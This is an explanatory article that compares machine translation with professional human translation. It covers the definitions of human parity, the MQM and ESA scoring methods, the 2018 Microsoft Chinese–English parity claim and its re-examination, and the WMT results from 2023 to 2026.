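# Machine translation and language understanding against human performance: whether the remaining human lead will last

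## How a machine translation is compared with a human one

In machine translation, software converts text or speech from one human language into another. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time professional translators were so clearly better that nobody needed a careful test to show it. Such a test is now necessary, at least for widely written languages. Other language understanding tasks, such as reading a passage and answering questions about it, have a similar history. Whether people will keep some advantage depends partly on the software and partly on how the advantage is measured, because its size varies with the person, the text and the judge used in the test.

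Four kinds of system have competed with human translators. Rule-based systems apply dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists write by hand. Statistical systems count how often phrases in one language line up with phrases in another in a large collection of existing translations, then assemble the most probable combination. Neural systems replace the phrase counts with a single network. Its encoder turns the source sentence x into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes the translation y one word at a time. The probability of the translation is the product of each word's probability given the source and the words already written: p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|y₁, x) · p(y₃|y₁, y₂, x), and so on. A large language model (LLM) such as Gemini, GPT or Claude also writes word by word, but it learns mostly from ordinary text, can do many tasks besides translation, and can take in a whole document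 along with instructions about style. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLMs had become the main approach by the 2025 edition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. WMT's shared tasks use human judges to compare systems on new texts, and much of the evidence on human and machine quality comes from them.

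### What "human parity" means

A claim of human parity means that judges find no reliable difference in quality between machine and human output under a stated test. The usual definition comes from *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), in which a Microsoft team claimed to have reached parity. The paper defines parity both intuitively and statistically. A machine reaches parity in the intuitive sense if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human's. It reaches parity in the statistical sense if people score both translations of every sentence in a test set and the two sets of scores show no statistically significant difference.

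The team adopted the statistical version and was fairly careful about its limits. Parity by this definition does not mean that the machine is better than the human or that its output is free of errors. A finding on one test set also may not hold for other kinds of text or other languages. The definition does not specify who the human translator is, what text is translated, how much of it the judge sees, who judges, or how the translations are scored.

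### The choices behind a comparison

A "human translation" can come from a bilingual amateur paid by the sentence, a professional hired through an agency, or a specialist in the subject. Amateurs are a poor benchmark. Hassan and colleagues observed that crowd workers often used an online translator, and that many seemed to have only a rudimentary grasp of one of the two languages. Professional translations also vary in quality. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) checked two professional translations of the same 150 Chinese sentences. One, which an editor had revised heavily for fluent English, had lost some of the meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 22 in the other.

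Subject knowledge can matter more than training in translation. In an experiment on specialised translation reported in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), experts in natural language processing corrected machine output and raised its human rating by 26 points on average, while translators raised it by 16. WMT's human translations come from professional agencies, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that those for WMT25 were not necessarily checked as a sworn or published translation would be. The "human" entry in a WMT table therefore represents roughly what an agency delivers on an ordinary job.

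The comparison also depends on whether the person translated from scratch, without starting from machine output, or post-edited, which means correcting a machine translation by hand. WMT (2026) encouraged post-editing for that year's human translations, and *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) lists two human entries, one post-edited and one from scratch. If a post-edited entry beats every machine, a person has added something to the machine's work, but this does not show that a person working alone would have won.

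Evaluators compare machine output against a reference translation, which is usually made by a human but can be made by a machine. In many WMT evaluations, the organisers also mix the reference in with the machine outputs, and judges score it like any other entry.

The choice of source text also affects the comparison. Test builders used to save money by using each translated pair in both directions, so about half of the "Chinese" sentences in a Chinese-to-English test had been translated from English. Translated text tends towards translationese, a simpler style that carries traces of the source language, which makes the test easier. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, re-examined WMT's human ratings from 2017 and 2018. In all 16 language directions they examined, systems scored higher on average when the input was itself a translation,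 by between 1.65 points out of 100 (Russian to English) and 18.04 (English to Latvian). WMT25 used only texts originally written in the source language. For news, speech and social media, its organisers also deliberately made the test harder by using a model to predict translation quality from the source text alone and keeping the documents with the lowest predicted quality. A gap between people and machines on such documents may not hold for everyday ones.

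Judges can notice errors in context that they would miss in a single sentence. Läubli and colleagues give the example of a Chinese news article about a festival in Hong Kong. The machine translated the festival's name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A judge who sees only the second sentence, in English, has little reason to suspect a mistake. Sentence-by-sentence tests also fail to measure part of a human translator's work, since people use the surrounding text to settle names, pronouns and tone.

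Finally, the result depends on who judges the translations. In the same study, professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, but agreement was low in both groups (0.254 and 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professionals re-mark translations that WMT had rated in 2020. The new ranking of systems correlated weakly with the original for English to German, which researchers and translators had first rated, and negatively for Chinese to English, which crowd workers had rated. Crowd workers also seemed to favour literal translations, which are easier to check. This would put human translators at a disadvantage, because they depart more freely from the wording of the source.

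Läubli and colleagues drew five recommendations from their experiments: use professional translators as judges, show them whole documents, have them rate fluency as well as accuracy, avoid reference translations heavily edited for fluency, and use source texts that are not themselves translations. A parity claim deserves less weight if the evaluation behind it departs from several of these.

### Scores from programs

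Human judging is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on programs that score translations, called automatic metrics. The oldest in common use is BLEU. It counts how many of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the machine's output also occur in the reference, combines the four proportions in a geometric mean, and lowers the score if the output is too short. A related metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters. Both reward similar wording rather than similar meaning. "The council put off the repairs" and "The city delayed the renovation" could translate the same sentence, but the only word they share is "the".

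Trained metrics are meant to avoid this problem. COMET and MetricX are neural networks that learn from past human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new translation. Some of these metrics compare the output with a reference, and others use only the source and the output. Evaluators also prompt LLMs to judge translations. These methods are useful for comparing versions of a system, but they can mislead when machine output is about as good as the human reference, so claims that a machine matches human translators need human judges.

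### Scores from people: MQM and ESA

The most detailed human method in regular use is MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics. Trained annotators mark errors by type and severity, and the score is a weighted sum. In the version that Freitag and colleagues set out, an annotator reads the translation beside its source, in document order, and goes through these steps for each segment (a sentence or a paragraph):

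1. Highlight each error, up to the five most severe.
2. Give it a category: accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, or local conventions such as date formats.
3. Give it a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but loses no meaning.
4. Add up the weights: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and only 0.1 for minor punctuation. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25.

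The segment's score is the average over annotators, and a system's score is the average over segments. Zero is perfect.

In an invented example, the German source is "Der Stadtrat hat die Sanierung der Brücke verschoben. Sie bleibt bis Ende Mai gesperrt, aber Fußgänger können sie weiterhin benutzen." (The city council has postponed the renovation of the bridge. It will stay closed until the end of May, but pedestrians can still use it.) The translation to score is "The city council has postponed the renovation of the bridge. It will stay closed until the end of March, but foot passengers can still use it."

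| Marked text | Problem | Category | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | The source has May | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| foot passengers | A term for people on ferries | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| space before the comma | Typographical slip | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 6.1. If a second annotator doesn't mark "foot passengers" as an error, that annotator's total is 5.1, and the segment's score is the average, 5.6. WMT reports these scores as negative numbers, so higher is better.

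One wrong month accounts for almost the whole score, which seems right for a notice about a bridge. The weight of 5 is a convention, though. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of that name, or ESA. The annotator marks each faulty span as minor or major, flags anything missing, and then, with the marks still visible, scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. There are no error categories, and the annotator chooses the score instead of calculating it from the marked errors. For the bridge notice, an annotator would mark "March" as major and "foot passengers" as minor, and might give the segment 60.

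There are good reasons to let a person choose the score instead of adding up error penalties. The total penalty grows with length, so a passage with two major errors scores −10 and the same passage printed twice scores −20, though its quality has not changed. A sum can also count one mistake twice. In the ESA paper's material, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses the verb for entering data. The wrong verb affects two separate words, so the annotator marked both, then gave the sentence a score of 70.

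ESA also does not need annotators trained in MQM, who are expensive and may not exist for small languages. In a trial on English to German, ESA and a new run of MQM each put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier high-quality MQM campaign. But on the same translations, annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment in the new MQM run and 3.37 in the earlier campaign. A score therefore means little outside the campaign that produced it, and an apparent trend across years may reflect changes in how strict the annotators were.

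Contrastive ESA is a newer variant in which the annotator sees several translations of the same source together. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, also tied the scores to descriptions, so that 85 or above means the text needs little or no proofreading and 20 or below means it needs to be translated again. In their English-to-Japanese trial, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average disagreement between two annotators from 20 points to 17. Annotators still disagree so much about single paragraphs that the method is usable only when scores are averaged over many. A translation also scores lower when a stronger one is shown beside it, but only by about half a point on average. WMT planned a contrastive evaluation for 2026.

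### The winning cluster, and why a tie is not equality

If the human translation averages 84 and a machine 86, the difference could be luck, so WMT groups entries using significance tests. For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues first sorted the entries by average score. They then compared pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two entries on every segment, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same entry. They counted a result below p = 0.05 as significant. Each entry's range of ranks extends up and down the list until it reaches a significantly different entry. Entries whose ranges overlap form a cluster, and the top cluster is the winning one.

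As a result, two entries in the same cluster are not always tied. Suppose A, B and C are the top three entries, with D far behind. If A is significantly better than C, but the test cannot separate B from either, the ranges for A, B and C are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Because these ranges overlap, all three entries share the winning cluster.

A real tie also doesn't show that two entries are equal. "No significant difference" means only that the test didn't detect one, and small or noisy tests often miss real differences. Graham and colleagues warn that a parity finding may be a Type II error, which is a failure to detect a real difference. The chance of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and they suggest a minimum of 0.8. With WMT's usual sample of 1,500 segments, power stays above 0.8 even for two systems so close that one scores lower than the other with probability 0.47, where 0.5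 would mean no difference. With 55 texts, the standard approximation for the same kind of test (rank-sum, two-sided) gives a power of about 0.08. A study of that size would miss the difference more than nine times in ten and could report parity.

Crude judging, like a small sample, makes parity easier to reach because it detects fewer differences. In WMT data that Kocmi and colleagues reviewed for the ESA paper, plain 0-to-100 scoring of whole paragraphs put many systems into a single cluster, while MQM distinguished more of them. The 2018 definition of parity does not require evaluators to show equality. To do that, they would have to choose in advance a gap too small to matter, say two points, and then show that the plausible range for the true gap lies entirely within that limit.

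### Three senses of a durable lead

People who say that human translators will stay ahead can mean quite different things.

People who say human translators still lead may mean that a competent hired professional currently does better than the best available system on a fair sample of what people need translated. A well-run contest can settle whether this is true for the languages tested, as of that date.

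People who say that humans still lead may mean a current lead on hard cases, such as wordplay, slang, garbled speech or languages with little written text. Humans can keep this lead after losing their lead on ordinary text. It is also easy to find, because test builders can search for material on which current systems fail. A gap found this way is partly a result of how the material was chosen, and it is weak evidence of how the next generation of systems will do.

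Or they may mean a lead that further progress would not remove. No single contest can establish this, because each one compares people only with the systems available at the time. An argument could support the claim by identifying something that translation requires and that better software could not supply. A gap that stayed the same size over several generations of systems, while other gaps shrank, would also support it. Annotators differ so much in strictness that measuring such a gap properly requires the same annotators to rate translations by old systems, new systems and people.

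## The 2018 claim of human parity in news translation

In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They acknowledged that earlier announcements of this kind had been too optimistic. This time the team released its translations and human ratings, so other researchers could test the claim on the same material. By August two groups had done so, and both concluded that the human translations were still better.

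### How the system worked

The system was built from neural networks of the Transformer type, in which the network weighs each word of a sentence against all the others. Training used about 18 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences, and some versions learned from another 35 or 50 million. The team added several techniques to this base:

- **Dual learning.** One model translates a Chinese sentence x into English as y, and a second model estimates how probable x is as a translation of y back into Chinese. The first model earns a reward of log p(x|y), so it learns to keep the information needed to recover the original.
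- **Two passes.** An ordinary decoder cannot see the words it has yet to write. Here a first decoder writes a draft, and a second decoder reads the whole draft and produces the final version.
- **Two directions.** One model writes from the first word to the last and another from the last to the first. Training penalises them for disagreeing, because a sentence that goes wrong near its end usually looks improbable to the model that starts there.
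- **Filtering.** The team converted Chinese and English sentences into comparable lists of numbers and discarded training pairs whose lists were too different.

The best version, Combo-6, combined nine such models. Each produced eight candidate translations, and a separate program chose among them. Combo-6 scored 28.4 BLEU, compared with 24.2 for the basic Transformer and 26.4 for the best system at WMT in 2017. It translated every sentence in isolation, which mattered when others re-examined the claim.

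### The scores behind the claim

The test material came from WMT's 2017 news set of 2,001 sentences. Fifteen bilingual crowd workers saw single sentences in random order, each with one translation, and rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers. It also standardised the scores so that a worker who gave low marks to everything would not distort the ranking.

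| Entry | Average score | Standardised score | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 | 1 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 | 1 |
| Human, post-editing Google Translate | 67.3 | 0.141 | 2 |
| Sogou, best WMT system of 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 | 3 |
| WMT's original human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 | 3 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 | −0.398 | 4 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 | 4 |

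Combo-6 and the from-scratch human translation shared the top cluster, which met the team's statistical definition of parity. WMT's human reference did no better than a 2017 machine translation system, so the result depended heavily on which human translation the team used for comparison.

The tie is also based on only about 200 different sentences. Each entry received at least 1,827 assessments, but the table pools three rounds of judging on the same sample, with nearly the same workers each time, and each sentence was meant to get three scores per round. The team ran three further rounds on new samples. The human translation scored higher than Combo-6 in all three (68.6 to 67.9, 67.4 to 65.3 and 66.6 to 65.2), though none of these differences was significant.

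Graham and colleagues' warning about weak tests applies to the fresh rounds, which each had a little over 600 assessments per entry. With 607 assessments, the power to detect the small quality difference used in the earlier 55-text example is about 0.44, so a round of that size would miss the difference more often than find it. The pooled rounds have a power of about 0.88, but they scored the same sentences repeatedly, so they cannot show how the system does on other text. The team did not combine the fresh samples because mixing samples could distort the standardised scores. The fresh rounds also do not prove a human lead, since the human would win all three one time in eight even if the two were equally good.

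### Source texts that were already translations

About half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test were originally English news, which translators working for WMT had put into Chinese. Combo-6 was translating those sentences back into English. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that this made the test too easy for the machine.

The researchers had five people rank three translations of each sentence: the human one made from scratch, Microsoft's and Google's. The judges worked through 49 news articles in order and could see the sentences before and after each one. From their 6,675 pairwise judgements, the researchers calculated a score for each translation using TrueSkill, a method that estimates strength from wins and losses. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference.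 On text originally written in English, Microsoft's translation scored 1.06 and the human one 0.77, a difference that was not significant.

The researchers also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings, which is stronger evidence because the judges and the method stay the same and only the choice of sentences changes. On text originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers had rated the human translation about five points out of 100 higher than Combo-6, and the difference was significant when the researchers analysed those sentences separately. On text that had been translated into Chinese, the human lead disappeared. Combo-6 scored more than six points higher than it had on original text and Google Translate more than ten, while the human score hardly rose.

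A likely reason is that translated Chinese is simpler. In samples of equal length, the original Chinese had a 13% higher ratio of distinct words to total words.

Other tests had the same problem. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) covers 17 translation directions from three years of WMT. It reports inflated human ratings of machine output and some changes in system rankings. The effect was larger in directions where systems were weaker. Some tests from before 2019 therefore made machine translation look closer to human quality than it was, and Graham and colleagues recommended leaving translated source texts out of test sets.

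### Sentences and whole documents

Microsoft's crowd workers had judged one sentence at a time. To measure how much this mattered, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk recruited professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience for *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). The study used only articles originally written in Chinese, with the same human and machine translations that Microsoft had found to be tied.

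Four translators judged adequacy, meaning how well each version conveyed the source. Four others judged fluency from the English alone. They chose the better of two versions, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article.

| Question | Text shown | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | No |
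| Adequacy | Document | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Fluency | Document | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | Yes (p < 0.001) |

When raters compared single sentences for adequacy, they slightly preferred the machine translation, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they compared whole documents, they significantly preferred the human translation. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translated the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

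The fluency result surprised the researchers, because fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural systems. They suggested that most of the adequacy judges, who were native Chinese speakers, may have been more forgiving of English that followed the Chinese wording closely. Microsoft had asked its workers only about meaning, so its test did not measure fluency, where the human lead was clearest.

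The experiment was small, though, and the judges often disagreed. When comparing whole documents for adequacy, one judge preferred the machine translation 26 times and the human one 24 times, while another preferred the human translation by 25 to 10. Several people rated each document, and the significance test treated their ratings as independent, which makes the adequacy result look stronger than it is. The sentence-level tie is also weak evidence, because with 189 untied judgements, a test like this would detect a true 55–45 preference only about one time in four.

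### The judges and the human translators

In the experiment by Toral and colleagues, two of the five judges were professional translators and three were language technology researchers. The professionals put the human translation 1.05 TrueSkill points ahead of Microsoft's. The researchers put it ahead by only 0.38, which was not significant. This suggests that people without translation training overlook differences that professionals notice, but five judges are too few to confirm this.

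Freitag and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2021, with newer systems. They took ten sets of translations from WMT 2020 in each of two directions, and had both crowd workers and professional translators score them from 0 to 6 with the document in view. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers' average scores ranged from 4.83 to 5.11, and a machine ranked first. The professionals' averages ranged from 3.89 to 4.34, and both human translations ranked above every machine. Part of the professionals' advantage as raters may come from averaging three of their ratings per segment, compared with one from the crowd.

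The same study's MQM scores, from a separate group of professionals, showed a wider gap. In Chinese to English, the two human translations had 3.43 and 3.62 penalty points per segment, and the best machine had 5.03. Nearly all of this difference came from major errors, while penalties for minor errors were about the same for people and machines. WMT's original judges had ranked one of these human translations below all eight machines. In English to German, they had ranked one of three human translations last of ten entries, but it came third under MQM, behind the other two. Three years after Microsoft's test set appeared, people still had a clear lead on the same task, Chinese-to-English news translation, when experts marked the errors.

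Toral and colleagues also found grammatical errors and mistranslations in the human translations into English that Microsoft had commissioned. One passage was originally the English phrase "A front-row seat to the stunning architecture of the Los Angeles Central Library", which had been translated into Chinese. Microsoft's human translator turned it back into English as "Take a look of the astounding architecture", while the machine wrote "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture". The researchers suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had edited machine output poorly, although Microsoft had asked for translation from scratch.

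In their 2020 paper, which reuses most of the data from the two 2018 studies, Läubli and colleagues added the second professional translation, which an editor had revised heavily for fluency. When translators saw whole documents, they preferred Microsoft's human translation to the revised one on adequacy by 64% to 27%. They had preferred it to the machine translation by only 52% to 37%. The machine translation was not significantly worse than the revised one on adequacy, even for whole documents, though it did much worse on fluency. A different human translator could therefore remove the human lead on adequacy.

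### The Czech system CUBBITT

A second claim from 2018 held up better. CUBBITT, built mainly at Charles University in Prague, translated English news into Czech. Its developers had far more Czech text than translated pairs, so they used software to translate Czech sentences into English and trained the system on the resulting pairs, a technique called back-translation. They alternated blocks of these artificial pairs with blocks of real ones instead of mixing them, then averaged the last eight saved versions of the network. At WMT 2018, judges who saw sentences in isolation rated CUBBITT's translations significantly higher than a professional agency's.

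Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming machine translation*, tested whether the objections to Microsoft's result also applied to CUBBITT's. CUBBITT had also won on the sentences originally written in English, so translated source text could not explain its success. They then ran a new evaluation using only English originals. Judges scored each sentence for adequacy, fluency and overall quality, and could read the surrounding article as they did so. The table shows how often each translation scored higher. The remaining comparisons were ties.

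| Judges | Measure | CUBBITT better | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | Adequacy | 52% | 26% |
| Non-professionals | Fluency | 26% | 48% |
| Non-professionals | Overall | 41% | 38% |
| Professional translators | Adequacy | 49% | 33% |
| Professional translators | Fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Professional translators | Overall | 32% | 56% |

Every difference was significant except the one in the non-professionals' overall score. Even professional translators, with context, judged that the machine preserved meaning better than the agency had. They still preferred the human translation overall, apparently because they gave more weight to fluency, so whether the machine had caught up depended on what the reader wanted from a translation.

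The agency lost on adequacy largely because its translators added, left out or shifted meaning more often than CUBBITT did. CUBBITT made more errors that were visible only in the wider context, in 11.7% of sentences compared with 5.2% for the human translation. For WMT 2019, the organisers explicitly told the agency not to add or remove information, and showed judges the context. The human translation beat CUBBITT by 91.2 to 86.9. The texts and the scoring method had also changed, so the new instruction may explain only part of the reversal.

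Popel and colleagues also asked people to guess whether single sentences came from a person or a machine. Nine of 15 participants, three of them professional translators, could not reliably pick out CUBBITT's translations. With Google Translate, only one of 16 failed to do so. But each participant saw only about 100 sentences, and even the least accurate of the 15 guessed right 56% of the time. If the translations had been indistinguishable from human ones, about half the participants should have scored below 50%.

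The developers claimed less than general parity. They argued that human quality is not an upper limit for machines, and that systems like theirs might replace people where preserving meaning is the main aim. They still expected highly qualified translators with unlimited time to do better than any machine. They had compared their system with human translators only on English-to-Czech news, and the human translations came from an agency working under ordinary time pressure.

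### Faults in the test and faults in the system

Most objections to Microsoft's claim were about the test: translated source texts, a weak human translation, isolated sentences, crowd judges, a question that ignored fluency, and too little text. These faults made a human lead harder to see, but they do not show what the machine got wrong.

Microsoft's analysts checked 500 of Combo-6's sentences and recorded how many contained each type of error. The percentages add up to about 26%, so at most about a quarter of the sentences had any error. The analysts did not check the human translations in the same way, but Läubli and colleagues did, using similar categories plus one for errors visible only in context. One of them, a bilingual speaker of Chinese and English, checked 150 sentences without knowing which translations were human and which were machine.

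| Sentences with an error, out of 150 | Microsoft's human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 118 |
| Incorrect word | 51 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 56 |
| Wrong name | 16 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 17 |

By this stricter count, 79% of the machine's sentences and 54% of the human's contained an error. All the differences in the table are significant, but one of the paper's authors made every judgement.

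The machine made some of its errors because it translated each sentence separately. In an article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, it wrote "his family" in one place and "their hard work" in another. Läubli and colleagues anticipated in their 2018 paper that systems able to use a whole document might narrow this part of the gap. Wrong words and scrambled word order within a sentence needed a different remedy, since the system already had the whole sentence to work from.

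In 2019, WMT began using texts originally written in the source language and having judges rate translations in document context, two of the five changes that Läubli and colleagues later recommended. Under the new rules, the human English-to-Czech translation significantly outscored the same system that had beaten the human reference a year earlier. Läubli and colleagues report that the gap in standardised scores was 11–22% when judges rated isolated segments, 24% when they rated segments in context, and 39% when they rated whole documents. Toral and colleagues had also recommended that experienced professionals translate test sets from scratch, but WMT encouraged post-editing in 2026.

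The re-examinations showed that Microsoft's claim was premature, but they did not identify anything in news translation that better software could not learn, so they give little support to the idea of a permanent human lead. Better testing no longer guarantees a human win. In the English-to-Japanese trial of contrastive ESA, where professional translators judged documents in context, Zouhar and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the professional human translation in all four versions of the test. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe more recent claims of parity for widely used languages as claims of "layman human parity", a lower standard than the professional one Microsoft said it had reached.

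## Humans and machines in the WMT evaluations, 2023 to 2026

WMT's annual general translation task is the most regular contest between professional translators and machines. The human translation was in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024 and for 6 of 15 in 2025. In 2026 a human translation had the highest average score of any entry. Because the organisers changed the test every year, the apparent fall and recovery in the human lead may not be real.

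| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language pairs | 11 | 30, with human judging for 15 | 23 |
| Scoring | ESA | ESA, with MQM for two pairs | Contrastive ESA |
| Main change | Judges mark errors before scoring | Organisers select difficult texts | Graded instructions, and judges who see video and screenshots |
| Human entry | Reference translation | Reference translation | From scratch or post-edited, and missing for many pairs |
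| Human result | Winning cluster in 7 of 11 pairs | Winning cluster in 6 of 15 pairs | From-scratch translation first on average, post-editing second or eighth |

### The arrival of LLMs in 2023 and 2024

Only two entries in 2023 used LLMs, but they did well in most language pairs. One of them, GPT-4, was good at translating text by ordinary internet users but had more trouble with the gender of speakers and with specialised material such as legal text. Judges that year gave each translation a single score from 0 to 100, on a scale marked with descriptions of quality.

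*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the next round, in which professional annotators evaluated translations using the ESA method. The human results fit the paper's subtitle, "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". In four of the 11 language pairs, at least one machine scored significantly higher than the human reference, which put the reference outside the winning cluster.

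The figure of 7 in 11 is the share of pairs in which human translators did not clearly lose. They did not necessarily win those seven, since a machine in the same cluster may have had the higher average.

### Difficult texts in 2025

The 2025 findings are subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Good systems make so few serious errors on ordinary text that it is hard to rank them. Developers have the same problem with training material. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from the company Cohere. After the first of its five training steps, the model could already translate more than 90% of the training documents without a major error. The team discarded most of the easy documents because the model had little left to learn from them.

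WMT dealt with the problem through difficulty sampling, keeping the documents that a model predicted would be translated worst. The model makes its prediction without a translation of the document, so it does not pick out the mistakes of any particular system. But it was trained on ratings of earlier, mostly machine-made translations, so it is probably better at finding text that is hard for machines than text that is hard for people.

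If so, the selection should have helped the human translators, but they still missed the winning cluster in nine of the 15 language pairs that Kocmi and colleagues had people judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, led the machine systems in 14 of the 15, even though with 60 systems in the evaluation, one might have expected a different specialised system to lead in each language, partly by luck.

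The human result has at least two possible explanations. Gemini and a few other systems may now translate even difficult text better than competent professionals, or the professionals may have done unusually poor work on it. A thread full of slang or a garbled transcript takes much longer to translate well than a press release, and an agency working at ordinary rates may not allow the extra time. The WMT25 ranking is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because it includes no second, more careful human translation of the same texts.

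Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, took the best-rated translation of each paragraph in seven of the 2025 language pairs. Their ESA scores averaged 94.2 overall, with 98.9 for English to Simplified Chinese and 98.7 for Czech to German, but only 88.9 for English to Estonian and 83.4 for English to Icelandic. Picking the highest of many noisy ratings inflates the result, and a different entry may have produced the best version each time. Still, for the larger languages, at least one human or machine translation of most of the selected paragraphs was nearly perfect.

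The samples were also fairly small. The human evaluation data include 198 source texts for English to Chinese and 200 for English to Russian, each about a paragraph long, according to *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026). With 200 texts, a rank-sum test has about an 18% chance of detecting the small difference used in the earlier examples. WMT's test is more sensitive because it compares two translations of the same text, but it could still have missed a modest lead for either side in some of the six language pairs where the human translation reached the winning cluster.

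### The 2026 ranking

For the 2026 evaluation, WMT (2026) planned to attach instructions to each text, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary, return valid HTML, or reproduce the writer's slang and drawn-out spellings. Ignoring an instruction would count as a translation error. For spoken material, judges would compare the translation with the original video, while the systems also received an automatic transcript with mistakes in it. For social media, judges would see a screenshot of the page. WMT also switched to contrastive ESA for scoring.

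The organisers released the judgements in stages during August and September. The data include 102,060 assessments of 48 entries, with 561,481 marked errors. Kanojia and colleagues recomputed the results for the 16 language pairs in which they had entered their own system, PseudoRef. For each document, PseudoRef selects one of up to 26 translations produced by seven models. It came 13th of 44 entries in these pairs when the researchers averaged over segments, so it is a useful example of a machine in the upper middle of the ranking.

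Human translation from scratch came first. Post-editing came eighth, behind six participating systems, when the researchers averaged over segments, and second when they averaged over documents. The from-scratch result is the best recent evidence for a human lead, but it depends on several choices that the ranking doesn't show.

### Averaging by segment or by document

The released data do not include the method for calculating the official average. The two obvious methods are to average all the segment scores, or to average the segment scores within each document and then average the document scores.

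Suppose a test has two documents, a software file with 25 short strings and a spoken clip. Each string counts as one segment, and so does the whole clip. A machine scores 90 on every string and 60 on the clip, while a human translator scores 82 on everything. Averaging by segment puts the machine ahead, 88.8 to 82, because 25 of the 26 segments are software strings. Averaging by document puts the human ahead, 82 to 75, because the clip counts for half.

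In the 2026 documents on which judges scored PseudoRef, a software document had about 25 segments, a news article 12 and a social media thread four, while every spoken document had one. Spoken material therefore made up 19.8% of the segments but 66.1% of the documents. PseudoRef was weakest on speech, and its average fell from 75.8 when segments were weighted equally to 67.4 when documents were, which moved it from 13th place to 20th.

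Scores for the human translations hardly changed. On material that judges had also scored for PseudoRef, the post-edited translations averaged 80.5 by segment and 81.8 by document, while the from-scratch translations averaged 83.7 and 83.2. Post-editing rose from eighth to second, probably because the machines above it lost points on speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots.

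Averaging by segment gives a file of button labels 25 times the weight of a conversation, while averaging by document gives a short clip the same weight as a long article. Neither method weights by length, which a translation buyer who pays by the word might prefer. A human lead that appears under only one of these averages depends on the mix of material, so it is better to report results separately for each kind of text.

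### Comparing entries on the same material

Judges did not score every entry on the same segments. WMT had planned to sample dynamically so that people could judge all the submitted systems without scoring every translation. With this method, however, an entry can gain or lose several points depending on which texts it receives. Kanojia and colleagues therefore treat positions in the overall table as descriptive and compare entries on segments that judges scored for both.

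The from-scratch translation averaged 83.7 on the 1,363 segments it shared with PseudoRef, and the post-edited translation averaged 80.5 on the 1,470 it shared. PseudoRef scored 78.0 on the first set and 74.7 on the second, a gap of about the same size, so the from-scratch translation seems to have scored higher because its segments were easier.

| PseudoRef's deficit in ESA points | By segment | By document |
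|---|---|---|
| Behind human translation from scratch | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Behind human post-editing | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| Behind six of the strongest systems, in the pairs with human entries | 5.3 | 8.8 |

Against PseudoRef, the two human entries were practically level by segment, although one came first in the table and the other eighth. By document, post-editing led PseudoRef by slightly more than translation from scratch did. The ranking gives little reason to think that translators do better when they ignore machine output. Before the human results came out, the automatic ranking in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* put post-editing far ahead, with an average rank of 1.3 compared with 13.3 for translation from scratch.

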